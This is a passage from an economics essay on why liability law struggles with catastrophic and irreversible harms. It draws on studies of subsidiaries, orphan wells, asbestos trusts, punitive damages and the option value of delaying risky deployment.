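The other, more important reason is that a judgment-proof firm may spend money on preventing accidents when it should be limiting their size. Imagine a chemical plant whose owner has $1 million and could do $50 million of harm, with a 1% chance of an accident. A $50,000 containment wall would limit the harm to $800,000. It would reduce the expected harm by $492,000 but the owner's expected loss by only $2,000, so the owner doesn't build it. Because an accident would then cost the owner $1 million rather than $800,000,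 the owner spends more on prevention than would be right with the wall in place. An inspector who looked only at prevention might therefore overestimate how careful the owner is.

In the working-paper version, Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest show that injurers take too much care only when their precautions lower the chance of an accident, not when they reduce only the harm.

### How firms put assets out of reach

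Shavell takes an injurer's assets as given, but firms have considerable control over theirs. Shareholders can generally lose only what they invested, and this limited liability also protects a parent company that owns a subsidiary. A company can therefore put a hazardous plant into a subsidiary with few assets, or hand the work to a small contractor. It can also pay out profits as dividends before any claims arrive. *The Judgement Proof Opportunity* models this decision.

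*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) describes a case from 1973, when Allied Chemical subcontracted its production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and the plant's emissions occasionally stopped traffic in the neighbourhood. The US Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company never paid because by then it was worth $32.

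Far larger companies have also gone bankrupt owing money for pollution. The EPA claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura, and recovered only a fraction of each claim. These sums were exceptional. *Environmental Spinoffs* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) cites estimates by Barth and McNichols that cleanup liabilities averaged between 1% and 22% of the market value of a company's shares. A company with liabilities in that range could pay if the law reached all its assets, so for ordinary pollution, how a business is organised may matter more than its total wealth.

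Limited liability has benefits, such as letting people invest in many companies without monitoring each one's managers. But the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in 1985 that many of these benefits do not extend to a parent company and its subsidiary. They saw this as a reason courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make a parent pay. Courts do so sparingly. *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (2015) describes how American victims of industrial disease tried to persuade the English courts to hold Cape Industries, a British asbestos manufacturer, liable for its subsidiaries, in a case they lost in 1990.

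Companies with more elaborate structures also seem to pollute more. Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that each additional layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. The layers may not be the cause, since companies may well add them around plants that were already dirty. Better evidence comes from legal changes that altered how much some firms could lose but not how much similar firms could.

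### What firms did when the law changed

In 1998, the US Supreme Court limited when parent companies must pay for their subsidiaries' pollution. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the EPA can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million each. Some federal appeals courts had also made parent companies pay for an insolvent subsidiary's site if they controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected these tests and held that a parent must pay only if it operated the polluting facility itself or abused the corporate form.

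Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the ruling as a natural experiment. The ruling gave new protection to parent companies with plants in seven of the eleven court circuits they studied. It changed little in the other four, where courts already followed a narrow rule on parent liability. Their data cover 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. They compared plants with the same parent, and plants using the same chemicals, across the two groups of circuits.

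After the ruling, toxic emissions into the ground rose by 5% to 9% at the newly protected plants relative to the others. Akey and Appel found that these plants also became 15% to 17% less likely to change their production processes to reduce pollution. Output and employment did not change noticeably, so the plants seem to have polluted more because they took less care, rather than because they produced more. The effect was strongest at the less solvent subsidiaries, as the theory predicts, since a parent's liability matters only if its subsidiary cannot pay. Plants without a parent company showed no increase, which makes a local economic upturn an unlikely explanation.

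The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Plants reported no ground emissions in about 85% of the observations, so the estimated percentage increase depends partly on how the analysis handles zeros, although Akey and Appel got similar results when they handled them differently. The legal change also affected whole circuits at once, and there were only eleven, but the increase remained when Akey and Appel dropped each circuit in turn. The EPA may also have pursued fewer firms that were close to insolvency, in which case the rise in pollution reflects a lower chance of enforcement as well as the parents' new protection.

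In *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, Bellon found a similar response to a 1996 law that reduced lenders' exposure to cleanup costs at their borrowers' sites. Firms whose lenders gained protection polluted more and cut their investment in pollution control by 14.7%. Lenders that still faced the risk charged more for their loans, which gave borrowers a reason to be careful.

Texas, by contrast, made it harder for firms to escape their debts. Oil and gas producers must plug their wells when they stop using them, but a bankrupt firm can leave its wells behind. These "orphan" wells may leak into groundwater. In an online appendix, Boomhower estimates the damage at about $120,000 per well but warns that the figure rests on strong assumptions. A 2001 law required every producer to post a bond or similar guarantee. Insurers who issued the bonds charged more to firms with poor finances or bad safety records.

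The bond requirement applied to each firm when its annual licence came up for renewal, starting in March 2002. The state had assigned the renewal months in advance, so Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could compare the output of firms that already had to hold bonds with that of firms that did not yet have to. In the smallest fifth of firms, 28% left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5% the year before. In the largest fifth, the rate stayed at about 7%. Output fell by about 5% among the smallest four-fifths of firms, and larger producers with better environmental records took over most of the lost production.

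Environmental outcomes also improved. Firms that left the industry abandoned about 0.025 orphan wells for every lease they had operated, down from about 0.08. Violations of water-protection rules fell by nearly a quarter. Well blowouts fell by 69%, but this is the weakest finding because blowouts are rare and Boomhower could count them only for the whole state, as many records did not identify the firm responsible. He also compared Texas with neighbouring Louisiana to check whether something outside Texas had caused the changes. With this comparison, the effects on exits and orphan wells were about the same, but the fall in blowouts shrank to 51%.

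Boomhower's results measure the effect of the whole bonding scheme, including the insurers' screening and the expense of getting a bond. Some careful firms may have left the industry only because they could not afford a bond. But if the old rules had already made small producers face the full cost of their wells, abandonments probably would not have fallen so sharply.

The bonds did not end the problem. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise* (Cowan 2026) puts the cost of plugging and cleaning up the state's orphan wells at a record $202 million. *Managing Environmental Liability* (Ho) found that required bonds were too small to cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well in 11 of 13 states. Firms can also transfer their wells to other firms. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman 2026) tracked hundreds of thousands of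 well transfers across the United States and found that low-revenue wells tend to go to low-revenue firms. The transferred wells produce about as much as similar wells, but their new owners are less likely to plug them.

Whether firms deliberately create small companies to avoid liability is harder to establish. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied workplace hazards that cause disease many years after exposure, which gives a company plenty of time to reorganize before anyone sues. Liability for such diseases expanded between 1967 and 1980, and they linked this expansion to more small firms entering hazardous industries in the United States. They inferred that large companies were divesting their dangerous work.

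The inference is plausible, but counts of new firms are not evidence of why people founded them. Federal workplace safety regulation also began in 1971, in the middle of the period, and could have affected large and small firms differently. Alberini and Austin looked for the same behaviour using state cleanup laws and data on toxic spills from 1987 to 1995. In 1999 they reported evidence consistent with firms shifting risky processes to smaller companies, and described the tendency as widespread. The abstract of a later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* is more cautious, suggesting that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes under strict liability but had not necessarily grown in number.

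Alberini and Austin also found that strict liability made spills less severe, which gives liability some support. They had to allow for states with serious spills being more likely to adopt strict liability, which at first made it seem to go with more spills. Limited assets weaken the incentive to take care, but they did not remove it across these industries as a whole.

### Harms larger than any company

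All these studies concern harms that some company could have paid for. An orphan well or a typical Superfund site would not bankrupt a major corporation, and the improvement in Texas came partly from moving production to firms that could bear the cost. If a harm would cost more than any company could pay, no such firm exists to take over the activity. Even for the few companies with market values above $1 trillion, much of that value is expected profits, which might disappear after a disaster before victims could collect. These companies would then be further below the 37% threshold than their share prices suggest.

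The size of these effects also can't be applied to catastrophes. Emissions and rule violations happen often enough for researchers to count them, but a 5% to 9% rise in ground pollution doesn't show how much more likely a rare catastrophe would become. The mechanism does apply, because in Shavell's model an injurer with $300 billion who could do $1 trillion of harm has the same weakened incentive to take care as one with $30,000 who could do $100,000.

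In their study of Bestfoods, Akey and Appel found that ground emissions rose by about 17% at plants with publicly traded parents, well above the figure for all plants, and that the increase came mainly from companies whose executives' pay rewarded risk-taking. This casts doubt on the idea that managers of a large company would be more cautious than a small driller because they have careers and reputations to protect. The same idea bears on developers of the most advanced AI systems. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also questions those developers' ability to pay.

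## When harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace

Even a company rich enough to pay for all the damage it does may expect not to be sued. Several things can lower *q*, the chance of a successful suit, and a legal reform that addresses one may not affect another.

### Why victims do not sue, or sue and lose

Some losses are too small to be worth a lawsuit. If a factory's soot costs each of a million residents $50 in cleaning, the total harm is $50 million, but no resident will spend thousands of dollars on a lawyer to recover $50. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, add that lawyers take part of any award and that crowded courts can delay it.

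Victims may be unable to show who caused their losses, even when the losses are large. Courts normally require proof that the probability that the defendant caused the harm is above 50%. Suppose a town would ordinarily have 100 cases of some cancer, and a plant's emissions raise the number to 140. The plant has caused 40 cancers, but the chance that it caused any particular one is 40 in 140, or 29%. Under this rule, all 140 patients would lose in court, even if everyone agreed on the figures.

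Delay makes proof harder still. Witnesses die, employers throw away records, and patients move away. Statutes of limitation set a deadline for suing, and if the time runs from exposure, a claim can expire before the victim falls ill. Landes and Posner treat uncertainty about causes and the delay between accident and injury as the basic problems of catastrophic accidents. The managers who decided how much to spend on safety may also have retired long before anyone sues.

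By then the company may have dissolved. Most American states let creditors pursue a dissolved corporation's former shareholders, but only for a short time, as Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note.

Other harms have no obvious plaintiff. People born a century from now cannot sue a company that is poisoning an aquifer today. The collapse of an ocean fishery hurts the public, but few people could show a personal loss that a court would recognise.

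A low chance of being sued can affect a firm differently from a lack of assets. A firm that victims successfully sue one time in ten expects to pay 10% of whatever harm it does, so it still saves money by making accidents smaller. The chemical plant owner with $1 million would save only $2,000 in expected losses by building a $50,000 containment wall. An owner who could pay in full but faced a 10% chance of a successful suit would save $49,200, just under the cost of the wall.

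Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan find, however, that when injurers are unlikely to be sued, negligence works no better than strict liability once courts apply but-for causation, the test that asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Foreseeability*, gives the example of a stadium that should have a 10-foot fence but has a 9-foot one. The owner is liable for balls that cross between 9 and 10 feet, but not for higher ones, which a proper fence would not have stopped. Falling slightly short of the standard therefore adds only slightly to the owner's damages, whereas the 37% threshold in the trillion-dollar example depended on damages jumping as soon as care fell below the standard. Shavell notes that the jump remains if the court cannot tell which accidents proper care would have prevented, which is often the case.

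### Asbestos

Manufacturers used asbestos, a fibrous mineral, in insulation and many other products for much of the twentieth century. Breathing the fibres can scar the lungs or cause mesothelioma, a cancer, usually decades later. A shipyard worker who breathed the dust in the 1940s might fall ill in the 1970s, after handling products from many companies.

More than 730,000 people filed asbestos claims in the United States between the early 1970s and the end of 2002, costing businesses and insurers more than $70 billion, according to figures from the research organisation RAND (Claims Journal, *Rand Study*, 2005). RAND found that claimants received 42 cents of each dollar, while 31 cents went to defence costs and 27 cents to plaintiffs' lawyers and related costs. Claimants received about $29 billion in total, an average of roughly $40,000 each. Most did not have cancer. The American Academy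 of Actuaries (2003) cites an estimate that more than 90% of the claims filed in 2000 were for non-malignant conditions.

Johns-Manville and UNR Industries filed the first asbestos bankruptcies in 1982. Over the next three decades the total reached nearly 100 companies, according to the consultancy Bates White. Most used a section of American bankruptcy law that lets a company transfer present and future asbestos claims against it to a trust and stay in business.

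The trusts must save money for people who have not yet fallen ill, so many pay only a small percentage of what they judge a claim to be worth. The Celotex Asbestos Trust was paying 7% in June 2023, more than 32 years after Celotex went bankrupt. The Manville trust was paying 5.1% in 2025, according to Drugwatch, a website aimed at claimants. The law firm Motley Rice reports that the Manville trust has paid more than $5 billion to more than a million people, or about $5,000 each on average.

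Victims can often claim from several trusts and also sue companies that are still solvent, so one trust's percentage understates their total compensation. But some people were exposed only to bankrupt companies' products and depend entirely on the trusts. RAND's *Links Between Asbestos Bankruptcy Trusts, Tort Cases Examined* (2011) warns that paying more to today's plaintiffs would leave less for such people later.

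Plaintiffs filed 4,244 asbestos lawsuits in 2025, the most since 2017, and Legal Newsline (2026) attributes much of the growth to claims about asbestos in talc products. Finding the responsible company is still difficult. The consultancy Milliman reports that plaintiffs often name dozens or hundreds of defendants in one suit, and estimates that courts may dismiss the cases against 60% to 80% of them.

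Asbestos victims sued in huge numbers, partly because mesothelioma rarely has a cause other than asbestos. A pollutant that slightly raised the rate of a common cancer would probably lead to far fewer suits. Even the asbestos suits came too late to protect people who were already ill, since damages in the 1980s could not undo exposure in shipyards in the 1940s. The prospect of damages had not protected them either, because manufacturers either did not foresee having to pay or did not expect to.

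### Multiplying the damages

If victims successfully sue only one time in ten, a firm that does $1 million of harm expects to pay $100,000. In theory, a court can restore the firm's incentive to take the right amount of care by multiplying damages by 1/*q*, where *q* is the chance of a successful suit. Here the multiplier is ten, so the firm has a 10% chance of paying $10 million, and its expected payment equals the $1 million of harm.

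American courts award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, mainly for malice, conscious disregard for others or other outrageous conduct. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that they are ordinarily needed for deterrence only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Calandrillo (2012) likewise finds no economic justification for requiring reprehensible conduct before awarding them. On this view, a factory that leaked a chemical into a river in plain sight would pay ordinary damages, while one that leaked the same amount where nobody was likely to notice would pay a multiple of those damages, even if it meant no harm.

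A court has to estimate *q* to choose the right multiple. That is difficult because harms that nobody traced leave no court records and because the prospect of a tenfold award would itself attract more lawsuits.

The remedy fails for catastrophic harm even if the court knows *q* exactly. The table shows what happens if the firm with $50 billion in assets faces a 10% chance of a successful suit.

| Harm | Damages multiplied by ten | What the firm could pay of them | Expected payment, ordinary damages | Expected payment, multiplied damages |
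|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $0.1 billion | $1 billion |
| $5 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $5 billion |
| $20 billion | $200 billion | $50 billion | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 trillion | $50 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |

The multiplier makes up the whole shortfall for harms of up to $5 billion, which is *qy*, the chance of suit times the firm's assets. For larger harms it makes up only part of the shortfall. Once the harm exceeds the firm's assets, it adds nothing, because ordinary damages would already take everything the firm owns. In the trillion-dollar case, the firm expects to pay half a percent of the harm with or without the multiplier, so by the earlier formula the accident is 200 times as likely as it should be.

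Multiplied damages would also have made the asbestos bankruptcies worse for later victims, because higher awards to the first people who sued would have used up the companies' money sooner.

### Legal repairs and their limits

Class actions combine many small, similar claims into one, so the million residents could sue together for $50 million, but they would still have to prove where the soot came from. Collective lawsuits can also draw in weak claims. RAND's *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* notes that mass litigation opened the courts to anyone who could prove exposure to asbestos, even people with minor claims, and that this may leave too little money for future victims with fatal injuries.

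Market-share liability helps victims who know which product hurt them but not which company made it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a California court applied it to DES, a drug that many companies had sold to pregnant women and that harmed some of their daughters years later. If two firms sold 60% and 40% of such a drug, and 1,000 victims lost $100,000 each, the larger firm would pay the whole $100 million under the 50% rule. The smaller firm, which caused $40 million of the harm, would pay nothing in every case, a problem that Ben-Shahar discusses as "recurring misses". Under market-share liability, the firms would pay $60 million and $40 million.

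Proportional liability applies the same principle to any uncertain cause. The plant that probably caused 29% of the town's cancers would pay 29% of every patient's losses, which adds up to the full cost of 40 cancers. Many patients would receive money from a plant that had not harmed them, and those it did harm would receive less than a third of their losses.

This is one reason some scholars prefer the 50% rule. As Ben-Shahar recounts, Kaye argued in 1982 that it minimises errors in payment. If the harm is $100 and there is a 40% chance that the defendant caused it, letting the defendant off produces an average error of $40. Making it pay $40 produces an error of $60 if it caused the harm and $40 if it didn't, an average of $48. Shavell instead judges the rules by how much care they lead firms to take, which depends on how much a firm pays in total rather than on accuracy in each case. Proportional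 liability does better by that test, which is the more relevant one if the aim is to prevent harm.

Courts have seldom used proportional liability, though. Shavell points out that it lets victims sue anyone who might have caused their losses, which could make litigation much more expensive. Dividing damages by market share can also weaken a firm's incentive to make its own product safer. If a firm with 20% of the market prevents $1 million of harm, its bill falls by only $200,000, and its competitors save the rest. This would matter more if a harm built up from many firms' use of AI systems. Courts could correct the problem by making firms with riskier products pay a larger share of the damages, but they would need to know how risky each product was.

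A more radical proposal would make firms pay for exposing people to a risk, whether or not harm follows. Someone exposed to a 1% chance of a disease that would cost $500,000 could claim $5,000 immediately, while the firm still existed. But people who later fell ill would have received only a hundredth of their loss, and Ben-Shahar warns that such small awards may give people too little reason to sue.

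Public authorities can bring claims that no private person would. The US Superfund law lets them hold the owner of a polluted site liable without proof that the owner caused the pollution. That law and a 2004 European Union directive also provide for cleanup when nobody can identify a responsible party, but this does not deter a polluter who expects to remain unknown.

Legislatures can also give claimants more time. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note that the EU directive gives authorities five years to recover cleanup costs, starting when they finish the work or identify the liable party, whichever is later. A longer deadline helps people whose disease appears slowly, but it does not preserve the evidence or keep the liable company in business.

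Courts can also make causation easier to prove. Bentata notes that judges may accept a breach of regulation as evidence that a defendant caused the harm. This works only if a regulator has already written a suitable rule.

### When no court is left

Elliott argues in *Goal Analysis versus Institutional Analysis of Toxic Compensation Systems* that changing legal doctrine cannot solve many of the problems of compensating people for toxic exposure. Changing doctrine would not help if a disaster stopped the courts from working. After a large nuclear war, or a pandemic that killed most people, there might be no judge, plaintiff or defendant. If so, the chance of suit would be zero under any legal rule, and no multiplier could raise the expected payment. In Shavell's model, a firm that faces no chance of suit takes no care, however rich it is.

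Real firms would take some care, if only because their owners and staff would not want to die. But fear for their own lives would not make them consider the losses of almost everyone else. Precautions against smaller accidents can also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. A laboratory that improves its air filters for fear of being sued over one infected neighbour also makes a pandemic less likely. But it might save very little in damages by studying a less contagious virus, even if that choice did far more to prevent a pandemic.

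Liability can fail in disasters much less severe than the collapse of society. Shavell assumes that the chance of suit is the same for all harms, but it may fall as the harm grows. Suppose the firm with $50 billion would face an 80% chance of a successful suit after a $10 billion accident, but only a 1% chance after a $1 trillion accident that left the courts in chaos. It would expect to pay $8 billion for the smaller accident and $500 million for the larger (1% of the $50 billion it has), so the threat of damages would give it less reason to prevent the larger accident, even though the harm would be a hundred times as great.

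Public enforcement does not depend on victims coming forward. Inspectors only have to show that a firm broke a rule, without tracing an injury to the firm. A health agency with records for a whole region can notice that a town has 140 cancers instead of the expected 100, which no patient could discover from their own illness.

Fines for breaking a rule can be much smaller than damages and still deter firms, because they only have to outweigh what a firm saves by breaking the rule. In the trillion-dollar example, full care costs about $115 million. If inspectors catch one in ten firms that take no care, a fine of just over $1.15 billion makes complying cheaper. The firm with $50 billion could pay that fine, but it couldn't pay damages multiplied by ten, which would be $10 trillion.

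But enforcement of this kind requires a capable state. Officials have to recognise the danger early enough to write the rule, and inspectors need the legal power to enter a site and see its records, and the expertise to judge its precautions. The state also needs enough inspectors. If they caught only one violator in a thousand, the fine would have to exceed $115 billion, more than the firm could pay. The state could close unsafe sites instead of relying on fines, but it would still have to find them before the disaster.

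## What irreversibility adds to the case for prior rules

Permanent harm does not by itself weaken liability. Suppose a mining company might destroy a forest worth $2 billion. If it would certainly have to pay the full $2 billion, it has the right incentive to protect the forest, whether the trees would grow back in 50 years or never. In Shavell's model, permanence only makes *h*, the size of the harm, larger. Anyone who thinks irreversible harm calls for prior rules therefore has to explain why damages would be inadequate even when the injurer can pay and victims will sue.

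### Losses that money cannot measure or replace

One possible answer is that nobody can say what the forest is worth. Many people who will never visit a remote island would still pay to preserve it, and American federal courts have told agencies to consider this when they assess damage to natural resources. The value of a permanent loss also depends heavily on how much weight a court gives the future. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), the American judge Richard Posner notes that $1 a year forever is worth $1/*r* today, where *r* is the discount rate. A forest that provides $50 million of benefits a year is therefore worth $1.25 billion at a rate of 4% and $5 billion at 1%.

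But a regulator has to value the forest too, so the difficulty of measuring its worth is a problem for regulation as well as liability. If a court and a regulator both valued it at a tenth of its true worth, the company would take the same inadequate care under either.

Some losses also differ in kind from a loss of money. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the extinction of a species as an example. He means that money cannot replace what is lost, not that the loss is infinitely bad, since people do put prices on the risk of such losses. Damages paid after an extinction, or to the estate of someone who has died, can still deter future injurers, but they cannot restore the victim to their earlier position. Liability then cannot be justified as compensation, only as deterrence.

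Courts can act before harm occurs by issuing a preliminary injunction, which halts a project while a case proceeds. Sunstein notes that American federal courts take an especially precautionary approach when a project threatens irreparable environmental harm. Like a prior rule, an injunction can prevent harm, but only if someone sees the danger and sues in time.

### No earlier accidents to learn from

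Courts know a good deal about careful driving because they have seen so many crashes, but they have no such record for a disaster that has never happened and could happen only once. To apply Learned Hand's formula, a judge needs the probability of the loss, and for some risks the available estimates are almost useless.

In 2000, Brookhaven National Laboratory started up a particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Some people feared that its collisions might produce a "strangelet", a particle that would convert all the matter it touched and shrink the Earth to a sphere about 100 metres across. Most experts thought this extremely unlikely. *The Big One* (Parson 2007) reports the upper limits that two teams of physicists put on the annual risk. A team at the European laboratory CERN gave 1 in 500 million. The Brookhaven team gave 1 in 500,000, with alternatives of 1 in 50,000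 and 1 in 500 billion under different assumptions. The highest of these figures is ten million times the lowest, so a judge could have used them to support almost any verdict.

The lack of precedents weakens negligence more than strict liability, which sets no standard of care. This matters mainly because negligence is the better rule for firms that could pay for only part of the harm.

Like courts, regulators have no past disasters to study, but they can require tests and reports of near misses before anything goes badly wrong, whereas a court usually has to wait for a claim. Some organisations investigate voluntarily. Brookhaven's director, for example, commissioned the laboratory's risk assessment before authorising the collider to start.

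### The value of waiting

Sunstein's other idea of irreversibility comes from option theory. An investor may buy land with gold under it even though mining would cost too much today, because owning the land keeps open the option to mine later. Avoiding irreversible harm likewise keeps options open.

Two papers showed that delaying an irreversible decision can be valuable when more information will arrive later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when its value would become clearer later. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are risk-neutral. Such planners overlook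 quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Suppose a company has developed a genetically modified crop that would earn 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that it will prove harmful in the second period, when it would earn nothing and do 150 of damage by spreading into the wild. Once the seeds are out, nobody can recall them. Research during the first period will show whether the crop is dangerous. For simplicity, the company's earnings equal the crop's benefit to society.

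| | First period | Second period if safe (90%) | Second period if harmful (10%) | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 | 10 | −150 | 4 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy now, if the crop could be recalled | 10 | 10 | 0 | 19 |

A simple cost-benefit test compares deploying now with never deploying, and since 4 is more than 0, the crop passes. But waiting is worth 9. It gives up the first period's earnings of 10 and avoids an expected loss of 15. More generally, if *b* is what the first period would earn, *π* the chance of harm and *H* its size, waiting is better when

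*πH > b*.

In this example, waiting is better whenever the harm would exceed 100, but the simple test still approves the crop if the harm would be between 100 and 190. If the company could recall the crop at no cost, it should deploy it immediately.

Waiting is not always the better choice in more complicated models. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to give up consumption in one period for more in another. This might be true of people who badly need the crop this year.

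### When a rival would take the market

None of this yet requires a rule. A company that will have to pay the full 150 if harm occurs faces the same figures as in the table, so it will choose to wait. It would deploy early only if it expected to pay less than 100 on average when harm occurred, perhaps because it had few assets or because victims would win less than two-thirds of the time. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) applies the same reasoning about waiting to ordinary business investment, which a firm usually cannot undo but can postpone.

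This reasoning assumes the market will still be available to the company in the second period. If a rival would take it before then, waiting is worth 0 to the company and deploying is worth 4, so it deploys. Full liability does not prevent this, because the 4 is already net of all damages.

The number of rivals can determine whether companies wait. Suppose that whoever deploys first gets the whole market, and that companies deploying together share the earnings and damages equally. If two companies both wait, each can expect 4.5, slightly more than the 4 it would get by deploying alone, so each will wait if it trusts the other to wait. With three companies, waiting together is worth only 3 each, so each would rather deploy alone even if it were sure the others would wait. All three therefore deploy, and each gets 1.33 on average.

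A rule that bans sale of the crop until the research is finished raises the total from 4 to 9 and each company's share from 1.33 to 3, so the companies might welcome it. They could try to agree on a delay among themselves, but each would be tempted to break the agreement, and competition law often forbids such agreements between rivals. A national rule has a similar weakness if a foreign company can take the market.

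Courts could produce the same delay by awarding damages of more than 190 for harm of 150. Deploying early would then lose money on average, whatever rivals did. This is a reasonable alternative when companies can pay. For catastrophic harm they cannot pay even the ordinary damages, so the rule secures the delay more reliably.

### Learning without full deployment

Waiting is valuable only if someone learns something in the meantime. If the crop's dangers would show up only after farmers had planted it everywhere, a company that waited would know no more in the second period than in the first. Deploying at that point would lose 6 on average, so the company would never deploy. Waiting would be worth 0, and deploying immediately would be better.

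The research would also have to detect more than two-thirds of dangerous crops to justify the delay. If it detected only half, waiting would be worth 1.5, less than the 4 from deploying now.

Starting small is often sensible. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models firms that can deploy an AI system, wait, or run a pilot. In the model, a firm can learn how the system would work in its own organisation by running a pilot at limited cost, but not by waiting. However, the risk in the model is to the firm's own investment, and a pilot can be much less useful when the danger is to other people.

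Suppose the seed company first plants a tenth of the crop. If the damage would also be a tenth as large, the pilot earns 1, has an expected loss of 1.5, and lets the company deploy fully in the second period if the crop is safe. The total expected value is 8.5, more than twice that of deploying everywhere at once. But a small trial of something that spreads by itself can be as dangerous as a large one. If seeds escaping from a single field would do the full 150 of damage, the total is −5.

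*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) considers a firm that can learn both by scaling a technology up, which risks an irreversible mistake, and by letting time pass, which delays the benefits. It shows that a cap on the speed of scaling up, adjusted over time, gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator does not know how the firm learns or what it wants. Regulators seldom know either, so the result is useful to them. It supports a limit on pace over an outright ban, but such a limit does not help if even the first small step could cause the whole disaster.

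### Posner and Sunstein on catastrophic risk

Posner argues that society should treat catastrophes as it treats other risks, by comparing the annual cost of protection with the annual expected loss. His example in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006) is a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century, or an average of 2,500 a year. A warning system that substantially reduced that toll would be worth a moderate annual cost, but moving everyone away from the coast usually wouldn't be worth what it cost.

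He applied the same method to the Brookhaven collider, which cost $600 million to build and was expected to cost $130 million a year to run. He guessed that its research was worth $250 million a year, that the annual chance of a strangelet disaster was 1 in 10 million, and that human extinction would cost $600 trillion. He got the last figure by doubling 6 billion deaths to allow for future lives and valuing each life at $50,000. On these guesses, the risk adds $60 million a year to the collider's costs, enough to make it a bad investment.

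Parson shows that the conclusion depends heavily on the estimates used. On Posner's figures, the collider has a net benefit of $400 million over ten years before counting the risk of extinction, and a net loss of $100 million after. With CERN's upper limit for the risk, the expected loss from extinction falls from $500 million to $10 million, far less than the project's benefits. With a conventional value for each life, the cost of extinction would be 40 to 100 times Posner's figure. *Thinking about the indeterminate*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that economists cannot work out the best use of resources when risk analysts cannot estimate the size of the threat.

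Posner's method is more convincing for asteroids, whose orbits astronomers can track and whose past impacts they can count. He divided the roughly $4 million spent each year on asteroid defence by the roughly $3 quadrillion cost of an impact by a two-kilometre asteroid, which would kill 1.5 billion people. That spending would make sense only if the annual chance of such an impact were about 1 in 800 million. The estimated chance was about 1 in 250,000, so Posner concluded that governments should spend more. Parson finds this persuasive, although he notes that the calculation does not show whether any particular measure would reduce the risk, and if none would, the right amount to spend would be zero.

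Posner also thought that people in rich countries gain little from becoming richer, so new wealth is unlikely to be worth an increased risk of catastrophe. He called this a modest precautionary principle. Parson thinks the principle may well be right but is hardly more precise than the versions Posner rejected.

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposes two principles. The first is that regulators who do not know how likely or how large an irreversible harm is should pay something to keep the ability to prevent it later. This applies the reasoning of the crop example to government. The second is that regulators should take special precautions against the worst outcomes when catastrophe is possible.

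The second principle addresses a weakness of averages. A chapter on systems analysis in Bostrom and Cirkovic compares a 10% chance that groundwater will contain 2 parts per billion of a solvent with a 1 in 100,000 chance that it will contain 20,000. Both add 0.2 parts per billion to the expected concentration, but an official responsible for the water supply would not consider them equivalent. Whether the official should pay extra to avoid the second depends on attitudes to risk, which Shavell's model leaves out by assuming that society cares only about averages.

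Neither Posner nor Sunstein relies on damages to prevent these disasters. The abstract of *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, a chapter of Posner's 2004 book, even describes the law as contributing little to controlling them.

### The case against precaution

Delay can also do irreversible harm. If a regulator holds back a medicine for two years and it turns out to be safe, the patients who died waiting for it are as permanently lost as anyone it might have killed. Sunstein points out more generally that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time does not run backwards. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back, and the five years lost by delaying an Alaskan oil project cannot be recovered either.

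Precautions can also be irreversible. A power company that builds expensive pollution controls cannot recover the money if the pollution proves harmless, so option value may favour delay. Posner applied this argument to climate change. He thought it would make sense to wait for science to find a cheap solution if the disastrous effects were at least fifty years away. But he wanted faster action because of the danger of sudden warming, and he said nobody could assign a probability to it. He cited an episode about 11,000 years ago when temperatures rose by about 14°F in roughly a decade.

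A second objection concerns the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against possible harms before they have proof. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), Sunstein accepts weak versions, such as the one in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". He objects to a strong version that forbids anything that might cause serious harm. That version would forbid nuclear power because a reactor might melt down, and would also forbid closing the reactors because the coal plants that replaced them might worsen climate change. Since every choice carries some risk, including doing nothing, the strong version rules out every choice. In practice, people who invoke it have to ignore some of the risks, and it gives them no guidance about which.

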